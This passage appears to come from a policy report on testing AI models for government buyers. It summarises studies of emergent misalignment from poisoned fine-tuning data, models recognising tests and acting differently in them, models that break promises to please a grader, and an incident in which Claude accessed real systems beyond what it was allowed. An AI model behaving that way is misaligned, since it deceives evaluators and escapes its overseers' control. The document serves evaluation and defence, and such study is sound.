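Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on bad examples can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave seriously harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. For example, it praised Nazis and offered dangerous medical advice. Models trained on secure code did not do this, nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a class. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

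Later studies have confirmed the effect in some models but not all. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that misbehaviour rose on all six of its tests, by 23 percentage points on the one for deception. It also cites work that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure and secure code in four model families, and the insecure code made all four worse.

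A government archive could easily contain examples of this kind. Old software has security holes, and courts later overturned some old benefit decisions. The archive would also contain many good examples, which seems at first to solve the problem. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a little further training on correct answers suppressed the misbehaviour.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a model that does well on standard tests may still misbehave when a request resembles its training data. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, the model misbehaved less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which made the same questions look like the training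 data, the model misbehaved 22% of the time with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on recipes. Every fish recipe, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient, while the other recipes were normal. The model gave no harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to one who was bored on a fishing trip. Training on 10,000 good answers afterwards didn't fully solve the problem either. Models that had first learned from insecure code could still misbehave when a question contained cues from the code.

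Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and 20% is a lot of poisoned data for a real archive. Even so, the result means that an agency that fine-tunes a model on reports in a fixed message format should write some of its safety questions in that format. A vendor that hasn't seen the archive can't write these questions, and a standard public safety test won't include them.

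### Who should test the model again?

Whoever fine-tunes the model should repeat the basic safety tests immediately afterwards, on the exact version the fine-tuning produced. The quickest method is to ask the model the same questions before and after training and compare the answers. The vendor may know these questions, so a good score proves little by itself, but a sudden drop shows that the training did damage.

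The buyer's independent tester should then test the final version with questions that neither the vendor nor the program office has seen. This matters most when the agency fine-tunes the model in its own classified data centre. The vendor may not be allowed to examine the fine-tuned model, so its earlier promises apply only to the model before fine-tuning, and nobody will test the new version unless the agency does. The Pentagon's manual on withholding test data excludes generative AI, so it doesn't establish who is responsible for this test. The contract can assign that responsibility and require the vendor to hand over its own safety tests for the agency to rerun.

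### When the model can tell that it is in a test

Keeping test items secret stops a vendor from preparing for them, but a model could still detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests. The truck software sees only photographs, so it has few clues that it is in a test. A chatbot has more, because the names, dates, instructions and file paths it reads are often slightly wrong in a test.

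Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well twelve language models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 records of people using models for real work. Each model read the records and answered questions about whether they came from a test. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

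This shows that models can spot a test when researchers ask them directly, but they may not think about it otherwise. Measurements of internal activity give a buyer better evidence of whether a model recognizes tests unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites one that found signs of test recognition on about 26% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of real conversations with Claude. Memory may explain part of that gap, since leading models had already seen some of those tasks.

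A model's visible reasoning is a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being in a test, but treats that rate as a lower limit because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves, and the evidence on that is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled a simulated robot. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other models showed a difference in the same direction. But the hazards may have been more obvious in the episodes where models suspected a test, which would both reveal the test and make the safe choice easier. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was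 probably in a test and that refusing might be correct, but still poured the dangerous liquid.

Other studies have found different results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. Experiments that change a model's internal activity provide stronger evidence, because they compare the same model on the same task. These experiments do show effects on safety, but the size and direction vary between models, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). A model can also behave worse in a test because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

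Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1% of the risky requests it treats as real, but to only 0.1% of those it treats as tests. It treats 60% of the tester's requests as tests, and 1% of real ones. The measured failure rate will be 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 1% = 0.46%, less than half the 0.99% rate in use. As with leaked items, adding more questions of the same kind would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

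*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that an outside organisation declined to assess one model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognise the tests. Developers have the best data on this problem but don't always publish how it affects their results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. Internal measurements linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of the company's automated audits, up from 36% for an earlier model. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

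An agency can make its test harder to recognise by copying the wording and layout of real requests, including the spelling mistakes, and mixing the test questions with ordinary work. Li and colleagues have published their tools, so a tester could check the planned questions by mixing them with real ones, asking several models to pick out the test questions, and rewriting any that the models identify. The tester should do this on government computers to avoid leaking the test.

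### Models that side with the grader

A related worry is that training teaches some models to do whatever scores well. In reinforcement learning, the rewards often come from an automated grader that scores the model's answers. A model that tries to do the task well and one that has learned to satisfy the grader usually behave alike, because the grader usually rewards good work. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test them in cases where satisfying the grader conflicts with what someone else wants.

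Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this by changing what models believed. Their method works like this:

1. The researchers generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, that describe a fictional world. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round.
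2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership prefer, never how a model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do. If the behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is siding with the grader.

The researchers first tested the method on models deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party each time on a set of short coding tasks. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during training, before any safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded honesty.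 An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. On fourteen sets of coding tasks, the later versions also tended to follow the grader more in harmless matters, such as which quotation marks to use.

The late version broke its promise nearly as often before it had read any of the documents. Learning that the grader wanted honesty did change its behaviour. This is troubling for a buyer because a perfect score on an honesty test might mean that the model is honest, or only that it has guessed what the test rewards.

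The study used versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release, and safety training might have changed the result. The promise-breaking figures come from a single task with about 300 trials in each condition. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader. Still, the finding fits how the models behaved elsewhere, and agents under evaluation have tried to find out how they were being scored.

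The method also reveals a risk in buyer-supplied data. The researchers changed the models' behaviour by training them on descriptions of what a grader prefers. If an agency hands over an archive that includes its test plans, scoring guides and old evaluation reports, the vendor's model may learn what the agency's testers reward, even if the archive contains no test questions. The agency should find and remove these documents before it releases any data.

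### When a known test does no harm

Some tests work just as well when the vendor knows them in advance. This is clearest when the tester can check a property completely. Suppose the truck software may send a location to another system only if an analyst has approved it, the video is live, and ten other conditions hold. Each of the twelve conditions is either true or false, so there are 2^12 = 4,096 combinations, and the tester can try all of them. The vendor can have the full list months earlier, because a vendor that prepares for every combination has made the system safe in all of them.

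When a program has too many possible inputs to test, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that none of them will break a given rule. Neither testing every input nor mathematical proof works for a system that decides whether a photograph shows an ambulance. Even a small black-and-white image has too many possible versions to check, and nobody can write down an exact rule for what counts as an ambulance.

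The buyer can often limit this problem by putting a simple, checkable barrier after the part it can't check. The software may still mislabel an ambulance, but it cannot send the location anywhere without approval. However, even a complete check of the barrier shows only that it enforces its stated rule. If tired analysts approve every alert, the barrier won't protect anyone, even though it works as designed.

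### Evidence other than test scores

A realistic trial avoids some problems with tests because its inputs are real. In the safest kind, the system runs alongside the existing process and nobody acts on its output. The truck software could process live video for a month while analysts work without it, and staff could then compare its results with the analysts'. Requests from real work also give a chatbot fewer signs that it is being tested. But dangerous situations are also rare in a month of real work, and an opponent may wait for deployment before trying anything.

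Monitoring after deployment provides many more trials, but only if somebody notices the failures. If monitoring catches half of all failures, 3,000 uses without a reported failure count as 1,500 trials, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate. An agency can estimate the share it catches by planting known failures in the records and counting how many its reviewers find.

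Records of training and testing can show things that a final test would not. The buyer can ask which behaviour the vendor rewarded, whether the training included exercises much like the safety tests, and whether early versions tried to cheat. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders find it hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on the published safety tests. Training records could help them tell.

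Such a review depends on searching the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A first search of about 141,000 records found three incidents but missed a set of records, also involving internet access, that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious. The review produced specific facts about what the models had done, but Anthropic chose the records and used its own model to read them.

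No single kind of evidence is enough, so the government can ask a vendor to combine several kinds in a structured safety argument. This document states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each, so that a critic can see which part is weak. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an example. It makes eight main claims about the risk from models that act against their developers' wishes, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

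METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged it most likely that the company was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

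METR's staff described their review as fairly lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or cut the review, although Jurkovic and colleagues say the company removed nothing and their conclusions didn't change. A government buyer could ask for better terms, such as access to the model and the right to show the results to Congress.

METR's reason for agreeing matters to a buyer as much as the agreement. An argument that a model is safe because it can't do much harm no longer holds when the vendor delivers a more capable one. A buyer should therefore ask for each claim to specify the version and conditions it covers. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit along these lines, which produces a restricted claim instead of a score. For the truck software, such a claim might be that version 4 labelled none of 3,000 unseen ambulances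 as trucks, that this puts the failure rate below 0.1% if the photographs were independent and resembled those in use, and that nobody has tested the software against an opponent who disguises trucks as ambulances.
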